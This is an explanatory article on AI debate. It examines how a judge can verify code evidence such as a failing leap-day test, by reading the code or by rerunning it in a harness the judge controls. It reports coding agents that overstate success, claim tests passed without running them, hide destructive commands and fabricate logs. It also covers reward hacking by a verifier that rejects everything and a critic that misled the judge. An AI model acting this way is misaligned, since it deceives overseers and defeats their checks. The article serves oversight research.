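# Trusted execution environments for verifying code evidence in AI debates

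## What a failing test is worth in an AI debate

Debate is a method for overseeing AI systems in which two AI models argue opposite sides of a question and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, decides who wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for questions whose answers people can neither find nor check unaided. In that version, each model states an answer, and the two then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The debate is zero-sum, so each model has a reason to look for flaws in the other's case and show them to the judge. Developers would train the models on the judge's verdicts, hoping that honesty would be the winning strategy. This depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

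Experiments so far give debate qualified support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debates on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings, and some did worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions in front of a weaker AI judge. Without the critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, but critics with no word limit learned to win almost every time by writing at length. This is a reason to want evidence whose strength does not depend on how well or how much a debater writes.

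Code evidence is a claim about what a program did when somebody ran it, such as that a test failed, the program crashed, or a simulation gave a certain number. Few judges could read a large program through. The data-transfer tool curl, for instance, has about 180,000 lines (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). A claim that such a program is correct covers every input it could receive, so one input that produces a wrong answer refutes it. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies on this asymmetry to train a model to find faults in competition programs. A legal input that breaks a program establishes a failure, but a search that finds no such input does not establish that the program is correct. Passing tests can mean very little. In *Building to the Test* (2026), coding agents satisfied the tests while leaving the library that the user had requested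 dead or absent.

A failing test also suits the structure of debate. The full reason for an answer may be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but in the game that Irving and colleagues describe, the debaters follow a single path down the tree. A debater need only expose a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, and a failing test is about the shortest path that does so.

### The leap-day renewal test

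Suppose two models debate whether a scheduling library, which calculates when subscriptions renew, is correct. The defender says it is. The challenger responds with a test log in which a test of leap-day renewal fails. The test starts a yearly subscription on 29 February 2024 and expects the first renewal on 28 February 2025, but the log shows that the library returned 1 March.

A test is a short program that calls the code being examined with a chosen input and compares the result with an expectation. The rule for deciding whether a result is correct is called the oracle. Here the oracle is a single date that somebody chose.

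The log counts against the defender only if the judge believes that the challenger ran the test, that it used the version of the library under debate, that the environment was fair, and that the expected date is right. Any one of these can be false even if the others are true.

Software changes often, so the judge needs to know which version failed the test. A failure in last month's copy may be gone from today's. Engineers identify a copy by its hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if any bit of the copy changes. If the challenger's copy and the judge's copy have the same hash, the judge can treat them as the same. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build other agents, describes a mistake about versions. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had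 run.

The environment is everything around the program that can affect the result, such as the operating system, libraries, settings and the clock. For example, at the same moment, a program can print 28 February on a machine set to London time and 1 March on one set to Tokyo time. A container removes many such differences by packaging a program with the libraries and settings it needs, so that it starts from the same state on different machines. A sandbox instead limits what the code inside it can read, change or contact, which matters when the code comes from someone the judge does not trust.

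The test's expected date may be wrong, because a yearly subscription that starts on 29 February has no matching due date in a non-leap year. If the library's documentation specifies 1 March, the library is correct and the test is wrong.

### Three ways the log could mislead

The challenger could have invented the output. In May 2025 the maintainers of curl received a report of a security flaw, with a demonstration, a description of the set-up and a session from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. The supposedly flawed function did not exist in curl. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, later said on a slide that the crash had not happened and that the debugger session and the register contents (values held in the processor) were made up. According to Brockmeier, Stenberg told an audience that checking the report had wasted far too much time. A judge who has never seen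 the code would find such a report harder to check than Stenberg, who knows it. The judge cannot simply dismiss reports from AI tools either, because such tools have also helped Stenberg to find more than 100 genuine bugs that other methods had missed.

Outright fabrication seems to be much rarer than loose reporting. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In a separate set of 339 disputed claims, overstated success was the most common fault, at 69.3%. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) counted runs in which an agent claimed that tests had passed without running any, did not disclose a destructive command, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Gemini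 CLI did one of these in five of eighteen runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the agents never did. But these agents were doing ordinary work, with no opponent to beat. A model trained to win debates has more to gain from a false log, so the low figures should give a judge little reassurance.

A second possibility is that the run took place but the challenger tampered with the environment. It could swap in a faulty date library, change the clock, or edit the date that the test expects. In ordinary coding work, the temptation is instead to make failing tests pass, and *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) screened 504 steps of such work for signs of this. Agents had edited test files in 445 of them, which is expected when the task asks for new tests. The screen found no added skip markers (instructions to ignore a test) and no case in which the agent's version passed while the original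 tests failed. An edited test is therefore poor evidence of cheating by itself. Similarly, under the grading instructions for *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, a repair that preserves or strengthens what the test requires is legitimate if the agent discloses it accurately.

Lastly, the failure may be real and still not support the claim. A test can fail every time on the right version in a clean environment because its expected date contradicts the documentation. Or the challenger may argue from one wrong date that the library miscounts years throughout. Deng and colleagues treat a working counterexample as a check on a diagnosis, but do not call it proof of everything the diagnosis asserts. They also point out that when two programs disagree on an input, this does not show which one is wrong. The same problem arises when a challenger compares the library's date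 with a rival library's.

The defender can object to any of this, and the original proposal relies on such objections. In one game that Irving and colleagues describe, only the two debaters can see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If one of them lies about a colour, the other can reveal that pixel and win. In a version with machine players and handwritten digits, the judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters chose the six, even though one of the two was arguing for a wrong digit. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. Irving and colleagues make this a condition of the whole method, because nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. In the leap-day debate, the defender can answer the challenger's log with a log in which the test passes, which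 leaves the judge with two conflicting pieces of text and no view of the test itself being run.

### Verified quotation, and why code is harder

In debates about written texts, a verified quotation can serve the same purpose as the revealed pixel. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. Debaters put their quotations between markers. Software stripped the punctuation from the quotation and the story, put both in lower case, and labelled the quotation verified if it found an exact match and unverified if it did not. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations. AI judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate.

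When the researchers removed the quotations and left only the arguments, AI judges became less accurate because debaters on the wrong side could lie more easily. Quotations alone gave better results than quotations with arguments. However, AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite the label and the instruction.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used the same kind of check on a wider set of tasks. They found that debate helped where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and gave mixed results elsewhere. They also doubted whether a quotation checker is a realistic aid for humans overseeing a stronger AI. Khan and colleagues concede that a strong model may know things that nobody can easily cite or verify. This doubt applies less to code, since a computer can run a test without understanding the program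 or the debater's reasons for choosing it.

String matching can confirm that a quotation is real, but a real quotation can still mislead if it is chosen selectively. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) suggested that an opponent who looks for contrary passages could help expose this. String matching can also reject valid quotations. In *GRACE* (2026), a dataset of questions about Canadian law, the model often joined separate passages of an act into one quotation. A search for exact matches would have marked these legally valid quotations as fabricated, so the researchers sorted matches into six grades, from identical to unsupported.

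The result of running code is harder to check than a quotation, for reasons that no matching rule can fix. Software can compare a quotation with the story at any time, but a test run leaves only a log. Checking the log means running the test again, and the result may depend on the clock, the network or the order in which parts of the program finish. It also means executing a test that a debater wrote on the machine whose report the judge will rely on, whereas comparing a quotation doesn't run any of the debater's code. And while a verified quotation establishes that the words occur in the story, a repeated failure establishes only that the output broke the test's own rule, which the debater may also have written.

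### Four views of what should convince the judge

The judge needs a trusted execution environment in the everyday sense, a place to run code and get results the judge has reason to believe. An ordinary server under the judge's control might qualify. The computer industry uses the same phrase, usually shortened to TEE, for something much narrower, a processor-protected area for running code that can also produce a signed statement of which code it loaded. "Hardware enclave" is a less ambiguous name for it. A system can easily fit one meaning without fitting the other. An enclave will run a test as written even if the test's expected date is wrong, and a judge may have good reason to trust a server that contains no enclave.

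There are four views of what should convince the judge. The first is that careful reading is enough. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, a judge reversed a wrong verdict after a critic's objection led it to trace a new input through the program by hand. The second is that the judge should accept only a rerun. The debater hands over an evidence package (the test, the exact version of the program, a recipe for the environment and the command to run), and the judge runs it in a harness of software and machines that neither debater controls. The third is that if a rerun takes too many resources, or the original set-up is unavailable, the judge might instead trust a provenance record, a signed and tamper-evident statement of which inputs, tools and environment produced the output. The fourth is that the debaters should narrow their dispute to a single step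 of the computation, so that the judge reruns only that step.

These views differ on three questions. The first is whether a test gives the same result every time it runs. If honest tests fail only some of the time, a rerun that passes doesn't prove that a log showing a failure was false. The second is whether a debater's code can corrupt the system that checks it, which is a risk for a judge who reruns the code but not for one who only reads. The third is what a reproduced failure proves, which remains open even if the leap-day test fails every time on a machine nobody has tampered with.

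## Judging code evidence by reading it

A judge can check a good deal of code evidence without running anything. A counterexample consists of an input, the output the program gives and the output it should give. To check it, the judge traces the input through the code, reading only the lines it reaches. In the leap-day debate, the judge would start from 29 February 2024 and work through the renewal function line by line to see which date comes out. The effort depends on the length of that path, which may be a dozen lines in a library of many thousands.

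The defender should make a false trace easier to catch, because the trace goes wrong at a particular line and the defender has every reason to point to it. The judge then need only check that line. But a debater can describe a line of code falsely, which was not possible with the pixels in Irving and colleagues' game.

Reading also needs no equipment. Nobody has to rebuild the challenger's environment, and the challenger's test can't damage the judge's machine because it never runs there. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, one critique and one verdict on an existing solution to a programming problem cost only about two cents and took about two minutes for one set of models. Some reading is also unavoidable, because running the leap-day test cannot settle whether its expected date is right.

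### A weak judge with a critic to read

Elasky and colleagues measured how well such a judge does. One model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it. Both then argue for their positions, which they may not change. A weaker model from the same family reads the solution and the arguments and, without running anything, rules on whether the solution is correct. They compared this with "consultancy", in which the proposer argues alone. They used 976 problems from programming contests, where hidden tests settle who was right, and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one.

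They scored the judges by macro-F1 because plain accuracy overstates the skill of a judge who approves nearly everything. Precision (P) is the share of the solutions a judge calls wrong that really are wrong, and recall (R) is the share of all wrong solutions that the judge catches. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either figure is low. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for wrong solutions with the F1 for correct ones, weighting them equally however many there are of each. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal rewrote in June 2026, gives the example of a judge who approves every solution when 60.8% are correct. That judge is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

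| Debaters / judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points of macro-F1) | Judge did its own checking, no critic | Judge did its own checking, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
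| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Three pairings gained 14 to 16 points, and the other two showed no gain distinguishable from zero. Most of the improvement came from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions. With the Gemini models, for instance, wrongly approved solutions fell from 18.3% to 8.3% of all cases, while wrongly rejected ones were rare throughout. On two of the code pairings, the researchers also tried replacing the critic with a second proposer arguing for its own answer. One judge did no better than with a single proposer and the other did worse, so the critic's benefit did not come simply from giving the judge more to read.

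The size of the gains is less certain than the table suggests. Elasky and colleagues report gains of 7.6 to 10.9 points in plain accuracy. The gain on code also depends on the wording of the judge's instructions, and fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. They treat the lower figure as the more robust estimate.

For the last two columns of the table, Claude Opus read samples of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had done any checking of its own, such as tracing the code. No human has checked these labels, but the weaker judges did much less of their own checking when a critic was involved. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of correct verdicts when only the proposer spoke, in 31% when a critic spoke as well, and in 16% when it saw the critic's opening position without the speeches that followed. According to Elasky and colleagues, such judges summarised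 the critic's words as if they were testimony, while the better judges tried to verify them.

It is hard to say whether that habit explains the two failures, because in both pairings the critic was also no better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad ones, so the judge had little to gain by listening. The experiment had only five pairings, and the two conditions always failed together, so it cannot separate their effects.

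Even the successful judges may have relied on their critics more than the table suggests. In the Qwen pairing that gained 14 points, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is probably "just rubber stamping", although the prompt told the judge to verify the solution for itself. Some of the drop must reflect harder problems, since critics go wrong on those. Still, a judge that traced the code would probably have overruled a mistaken critic more often.

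The experiment provides less evidence about the defender's role. In the three pairings that gained, the judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. But the critics were free to agree with the proposer, and a commenter on the post objected that the setup was a "scaffolded grader", not adversarial debate. In a zero-sum debate, the challenger has to attack the program even when it is correct. No critic had to do that here, so the study largely leaves untested whether an opponent will expose a false trace.

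### A bug the judge found and a bug it made up

One transcript from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* shows how effective reading code can be. The program is given two numbers, n and s, and must produce a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or print "No" if no such tree exists. A node's subtree is the node and everything below it. The proposer's program printed "No" only when s was below n or above n(n + 1)/2.

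The upper limit is right, but the lower limit should be 2n − 1. The sum is smallest when all the other n − 1 nodes are directly beneath the root. The root's subtree then has size n and each of the others has size 1, which adds up to 2n − 1.

When the judge saw only the solution, it retraced the sample inputs from the problem statement, added one trivial case and approved the program. In the full debate it tried n = 3 and s = 3, an input that neither debater had used. Since 3 is not below 3, the program continues, attaches two nodes to the root and prints "Yes". The subtree sizes of that tree are 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5, not 3. The judge had found this failure by hand and was right to reject the program, which passed only four of the ten hidden tests.

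The researchers' summary of this case credits the critic with the argument about the minimum sum, but in the full transcript the critic agreed with the faulty program. In its reasoning, it worked out the correct minimum of 2n − 1 and recognised that the program might fail, but it had already taken a position and had been instructed not to change it. It then told the judge that no counterexample existed. A mistake in the critic's notes seems to have helped the judge. The notes listed a two-node tree with a sum of 2 as a passing test, when the sum can only be 3. A judge who had waited for the critic to expose the flaw would have approved the program.

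The same judge model also invented a flaw in another debate, where the program passed all ten hidden tests and both debaters called it correct. The judge ruled against the program, arguing that it would at one point write to position −1 of a list. In Python that is the last element, so the write would corrupt the data. The line just above checks for this case and prevents the write. The judge also produced two different traces of the same sample input, and neither matched what the program prints.

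Its instructions may have encouraged this. They told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, verify the program independently and produce a concrete failing input before ruling the program incorrect. In cases where the judge had overruled two debaters who agreed that a program was correct, the researchers found that it tended to make up counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes partway through. Removing these instructions raised the judge's score by about 8 points when the proposer argued alone and made little difference when there was a critic. The gpt-oss judge, by contrast, did worse without them in every format, partly because it more often returned verdicts that the software could not parse.

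A judge can also dismiss a valid counterexample. In a debate with the gpt-oss models, the correct answer for an input of 0 was 1, but the program printed 4. The critic pointed to this input but misreported the program's output as 0. The judge wrote a table of results in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1. The program had no such rule, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence.

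Critics made similar mistakes. They objected to correct programs in 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming debates, compared with 0.8% to 1.7% on the puzzles. The researchers attributed the difference to how easy it is to believe a false trace through code without running the program. In one of these debates, the critic's trace left out a line that lowers a counter at the end of each pass through a loop. The proposer pointed out the missing line, and the critic repeated the same trace. The opponent is supposed to help the judge by exposing such errors. The proposer did so, but the judge still faced the original problem of working out which of two accounts of the loop was true.

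### What a weak reviewer needs

Programs written for contests are well suited to judging by reading because they fit on a page or two. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, studied weak reviewers of changes to large, real projects. Each reviewer read a patch (a proposed change to the code) by a coding agent and chose to accept it, reject it or mark it uncertain. There was no opponent. The researchers collected 411 traces, records of an agent's work on a task, and labelled each one by running the project's official tests on the patch.

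They distinguish three kinds of evidence. Testimony is whatever the agent supplies, including its summary and any test output in its record. Structured evidence is material that the review system has selected and organised, for example by matching each change to a requirement, but has not checked. Grounded evidence rests on a check that the review system ran itself, such as a test or a sound automatic analysis of the code. By this division, the challenger's leap-day log is testimony, even though it looks like machine output.

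In the main set of 154 traces, from GPT-5.4, 101 patches were defective, and 76 of those left out something the task required. Omissions are hard to see by reading. One task was to make the web framework Django reject any value other than True or False in a certain kind of database query. The agent's patch, which included a new test, checked whether the value was in the list (True, False). But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the patch still accepted 1, and nothing in it looks wrong to a reader who doesn't think of that input.

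Model reviewers that saw only the patch missed most omissions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, accepted all nine omissions in a preliminary set, and GPT-4.1 caught only 27%. Providing the full trace of the agent's actions did not solve the problem, as Qwen-2.5-32B caught 17% of omissions with it.

Reviewers caught far more defects when they were told what was missing. The researchers deleted one piece of logic from each of 15 correct patches. When told what had been deleted, GPT-4.1 went from catching 53% of the defects to catching all of them, and Llama-3.1-8B went from 7% to all of them. This is probably the study's best support for judging by reading, because a good challenger supplies the same kind of pointer. However, every pointer in this test was true. When the system organised the evidence on real patches and suggested, without checking, what might be missing, reviewers became suspicious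 of good and bad patches alike. On the preliminary set, GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of the defective patches and 86% of the acceptable ones.

The researchers then told the reviewers how each patch had done on the official tests. The table below gives the results for 122 further traces. Catch is the share of defective patches the reviewer rejected, and over-rejection is the share of acceptable patches it rejected.

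| Reviewer | Catch, structured evidence | Over-rejection, structured evidence | Catch, official test results | Over-rejection, official test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

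GPT-4.1 went from catching 69% of defects and rejecting 62% of good patches to making no mistakes. Model size was a poor predictor of performance. With structured evidence, the largest open model in the table caught fewer defects than the smallest.

Guo and colleagues call these perfect scores an upper bound, because the same official tests had determined which answers counted as correct and the prompt told reviewers to reject a patch if the relevant tests failed. Reviewers only had to read a result and act on it. The scores still suggest that most of these reviewers failed earlier because they lacked a decisive check, and that a very small model can judge well when it has one.

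Models sometimes got even this small job wrong. Qwen-2.5-72B still rejected almost half of the good patches. In a separate set of 61 correct patches, Llama-3.1-8B rejected ten, each time claiming that the official tests had failed while citing a line that showed they had passed. The researchers recommend that software act directly on a check's result when it is clear, instead of asking a small model to read it again. The same advice would apply to a debate with a weak AI judge.

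### Checks without the official tests

Outside an experiment, a judge has no official tests. Guo and colleagues therefore tried a system of successive checks that a real reviewer could use. The system first rejects submissions that change no code, then patches that introduce errors detectable by automatic analysis. Next, a language model reads the task and the patch and writes a test. The system keeps the test only if it fails on the old code because the requested behaviour is missing. It then runs the test on the patched code, accepting the patch if the test passes and rejecting it if the test fails. Llama-3.1-8B reviews any patch still undecided, voting five times.

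On 121 of the further traces, this system reached a decision in 89% of cases, and 33% of those decisions were wrong. It caught 76% of the defects but rejected 66% of the acceptable patches. On 59 traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reached a decision in 86% of cases, and 26% of those decisions were wrong. It caught 80% of those defects and rejected 67% of the acceptable patches. In the set of 121, the automatic checks settled only 36 cases. The system rejected 21 good patches in that set, and the small reviewer in the reading stage was responsible for 19 of those rejections.

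The generated tests were informative mainly when a patch failed them. Of the patches that failed one, 82% were defective, but only 30% of those that passed were acceptable. In one Django task, for example, the generated test covered one part of the required behaviour, and the patch passed it but failed the official tests.

The mix of patches explains some of this difference. About 74% of the 121 patches were defective, so a failing test raised the chance of a defect only from roughly 74% to 82%, and a passing test raised the chance that the patch was acceptable from roughly 26% to 30%. These comparisons are loose, because the patches that reached this stage may not resemble the whole set. But they suggest that a single failing test from a model is weaker evidence than the 82% implies, and that a single passing test is very weak evidence. A challenger's test in a debate might be better, because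 the defender will look for faults in it, or more misleading, because the challenger has an incentive to write a test that fails.

### Invented runs and overstated conclusions

How much a judge should discount testimony depends on how often it is false. Most of the disputed claims that Yang and colleagues classified overstated success. Only 3.8% misreported what the agent had done or when, and 6.2% misreported the result of a check. The sample includes a claim only if a user challenged it and the agent then admitted it was wrong, so an invented action that nobody noticed would not appear.

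When an agent overstates a result, it has typically run something real but claims more than the run showed. One agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for its host program. The test succeeded in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plug-in would start normally, but the plug-in hung on the user's next attempt. Another agent ran a tool that looks for errors in code, kept only the output line with the number of files checked (236) and fixes applied (none), and reported "All clean". That line shows that the check ran, but not that the tool found no errors. In other cases the result came from the wrong version. One agent reported that the live service was healthy after it sent out a fix, but the result came from the previous version, and the new one had not yet started.

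*AgentSWE* gives a lower rate for a narrower fault, in which an agent's final report says the work is complete but the agent's own records contradict it. This happened in six of 42 reports by agents that had built a new agent from scratch, and in three of 19 by agents that had tried to improve an existing one. None of the reports that admitted partial failure were contradicted. In 13 of 33 runs where the task was to extend an existing agent, the extended agent also reported outcomes that its own logs or saved state contradicted.

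Developers' own figures suggest rapid improvement. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) gives the rate of dishonest code summaries as 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the same card covers 886 sessions of Anthropic's internal use of Claude Mythos 5, a sister model. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) lists some of the recurring failures in those sessions, such as skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. These figures date quickly, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors of both models appeared on 1 September. The studies by Yang and colleagues, *AgentSWE* and Anthropic also count different things, so their figures should not be read as a trend.

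Overstated conclusions and invented runs pose very different problems for a judge who only reads. If the log is genuine, a careful judge can catch an overstatement by seeing from the log how little the agent tested. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the records of the work behind it. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, caught only 60% when the researchers gave it the same records and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. Reading therefore works better when the reader knows what to look for, such as a result from the wrong version or a test that covers only part of the claim.

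None of this helps detect an invented run, because the detector depends on records that the agent did not write to support its claim. In a debate, the challenger may supply both the claim and the log and can make them agree, so a consistent log doesn't help a judge tell an honest challenger from a competent liar.

### When reading is enough

The tree problem shows the conditions under which a judge can settle a disagreement about code by reading it. The judge could see every line that the input passed through, and the path was short. The problem statement fixed the correct output, so nobody could dispute it. The program used no clock, network or outside service, and the judge wrote out each step itself. Under these conditions, tracing a counterexample through the code is nearly as reliable as running it, provided that the judge is capable of tracing it. Some judges are not, even on programs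 of this size, as the invented list error shows.

The debaters sometimes agree on what the code does, which saves the judge from having to check it. If the defender accepts that the library returns 1 March for the leap-day test and argues only that 1 March is the right answer, the judge has no reason to run the test. A concession like this is good evidence because it goes against the defender's interest. Agreement between a proposer and a critic who may both benefit from it is much weaker evidence, as the critic in the tree debate showed.

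Without such a concession, the leap-day library is harder to judge than it looks. Its renewal function may just add one to the year and pass the result to a separate date library. Some date libraries turn 29 February 2025 into 1 March, some move it back to 28 February, and some report an error. The judge would have to know which date library, version and settings the program uses, and then read that library's code too. Each extra layer of code gives the judge another chance to make a mistake and the debaters another chance to describe the code falsely. A failure that depends on timing, or on the order in which parts of a program finish, may be impossible to trace by reading the code.

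A bare log is the hardest evidence to judge by reading. The judge may be able to show that the log conflicts with the code, or that the challenger has inferred too much from it, but cannot show by reading alone that the run took place.

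## Rerunning the test in a harness the judge controls

A judge who cannot tell a genuine log from an invented one can ignore the logs and run the test. On this view, the judge uses a debater's report of a failure only to decide what to try, and treats the result of the run as the evidence. *ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that probe systems for security flaws, applies part of this rule to written reports. When its reviewers disagree, a model settles the disagreement under the instruction that an excerpt from an agent's report "proves only what the report says".

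*When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (2026) gives a reason for such a rule. If the evidence depends on the answer under review, a checker ends up rereading that answer and agreeing with it. The paper adds that when a judge has to choose between two programs, the evidence must also differ between them. Even a perfectly reliable leap-day test gives the judge no reason to prefer either program if both fail it.

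No judge in a published debate experiment appears to have rerun the debaters' evidence. The judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* only read the code. Kenton and colleagues told their judge that nobody in the debate could execute code, search or use a calculator. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), debaters are prompted to run tests against both sides and list two to four of them as passed or failed. The judge sees only what the debaters write, so a debater could report a pass without testing anything. The evidence for rerunning therefore comes from systems outside debate, where software checks what an AI model submits.

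### The protocol on the leap-day test

Before either debater gathers evidence, the judge records hashes of the scheduling library and all its dependencies, including the date library that does the arithmetic. Otherwise the defender could repair the renewal function after seeing the challenge, or the challenger could search old versions for one that fails. The judge also announces which inputs are legal, how long a run may take, and how many times the harness will repeat the test, since some tests fail only intermittently.

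The challenger then submits the leap-day test in an evidence package. If the package includes a log, the harness should remove the log before the judge sees it. Telling the judge to ignore the log may not be enough, since some AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments believed quotations that were labelled unverified.

The judge builds the environment from the recipe in the package, on its own clean base. It does not accept a finished container from the challenger, because a container could hide an altered date library among thousands of files. A recipe is a short text that the defender can read, and a line that changes the clock would be easy to notice. Every run starts from a new copy of the environment, so nothing left over from an earlier package can affect it.

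The harness runs the test in a sandbox with no network access and limits on time and memory. It might also run the test with an ordinary start date, which should not trigger the failure. The code in the sandbox returns only the renewal date, and a program outside the sandbox compares it with the expected date. If the test could report its own result, the challenger could submit one that prints "FAILED" whatever the library does.

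Both debaters receive the same report, which gives the hash, the recipe, the command, the date returned and the outcome. The defender might then object that the recipe enables an option the library does not support, in which case the judge can rerun the test without that option. It might instead cite documentation that specifies 1 March, and rerunning the test would not settle that dispute.

The defender can also submit a package in which the leap-day test passes. The judge can run both packages, which it could not do with two conflicting logs. If each package gives the promised result, some difference between them, such as a setting in the recipe, must explain why the results differ. The debaters can then argue about which setting is fair, a much narrower question than whether the library is correct.

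### A verifier that has to hand over an input

Deng and colleagues built a system that works much like the middle of this protocol. Their model, ARBITER, receives a programming contest problem and a proposed solution. It can write and run its own tests in a sandbox before submitting a verdict, a diagnosis in ordinary language, and a generator, which is a short Python program that prints one input. The generator is empty if ARBITER accepts the solution or predicts that it will not compile.

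A separate judge system then runs the generator, checks that the input obeys the limits in the problem statement, and runs both the disputed program and a reference solution on that input. The counterexample succeeds only if the input is legal and the disputed program fails, whether by giving a wrong answer, crashing, or using too much time or memory. Results from ARBITER's own sandbox do not count. ARBITER has no access to the hidden tests, the reference solution or the software that checks inputs and outputs, and it is not told whether its counterexample worked.

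The researchers trained ARBITER with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training favours those that earn a higher reward. For a faulty program, they divided the reward as follows.

| What the judge system confirms | Reward |
|---|---|
| ARBITER was right to reject the program | 0.05 |
| The generator runs | 0.05 |
| The input is legal | 0.10 |
| The input breaks the program | 0.75 |
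| ARBITER named the right type of failure | 0.05 |

Rejecting a faulty program without evidence therefore earns a twentieth of the full reward, and even an accurate diagnosis adds nothing. Correctly accepting a program earns the full 1.00, with no input required. An input that breaks a program the official tests had accepted earns a 0.10 bonus.

A trial run shows why the researchers gave the verdict so little weight. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the model could do well by rejecting nearly everything, since 85% of the training programs were faulty. Its reward rose during training, but its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%. Its average number of tool calls per attempt fell from 4.9 to below one, and the share of attempts that used no tools rose from 45% to above 70%. Debate could have the same problem, because Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters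 on the judge's verdicts. If a judge accepts reported failures without running them, training gives a challenger little reason to run them.

Training with the full reward worked much better. ARBITER broke 62.67% of faulty programs, compared with 40.61% for the underlying model with tools and 16.10% without them. On 900 programs for problems from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), its accuracy in accepting or rejecting programs rose from 71.41% to 87.41%. Some larger models broke more faulty programs, even without tools. GPT-5.5 broke 81.51%, but its output cost about 29 cents per program, compared with less than half a cent for ARBITER.

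The judge system's checks rejected many of ARBITER's submissions. One set of test programs had passed their standard tests before a member of the public exposed a fault. The generators ARBITER submitted for these programs ran 99% of the time, 95% of the resulting inputs were legal, and 70% of the legal inputs broke the program, so about 66% of submissions exposed a fault. Every program in the set was faulty, so ARBITER was right to reject them, but about a third of its counterexamples did not show a fault. A judge who accepted those counterexamples without checking them would have reached the right verdict using wrong evidence.

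Rerunning can also reveal bugs that trusted tests miss. One program passed all the official USACO tests but contained a loop whose number of iterations grew with the square of the largest group of identical entries. ARBITER put all 200,000 entries in one group, which made the loop run 40 billion times and exceed the time limit. Another program used zero to mean "no constraint recorded", although zero was also a legal constraint, and ARBITER made it fail with a 14-byte input.

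The diagnoses were less reliable than the confirmed counterexamples but still useful. Three competitive programmers examined 400 of them and judged 83% correct. In 37 cases ARBITER claimed, without a working counterexample, that a program with full marks had a bug. This protocol would reject such claims. In ten of twelve comparisons, another model repaired its programs better with ARBITER's verdict and diagnosis than with the verdict and generator. On the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, ARBITER's feedback raised that model's expected score to 385.46, above the gold-medal threshold of 361.12, while feedback from the contest's own judge raised it to 334.6. A debater's explanation can therefore help the judge decide where to look, but it should not count as proof that a failure occurred.

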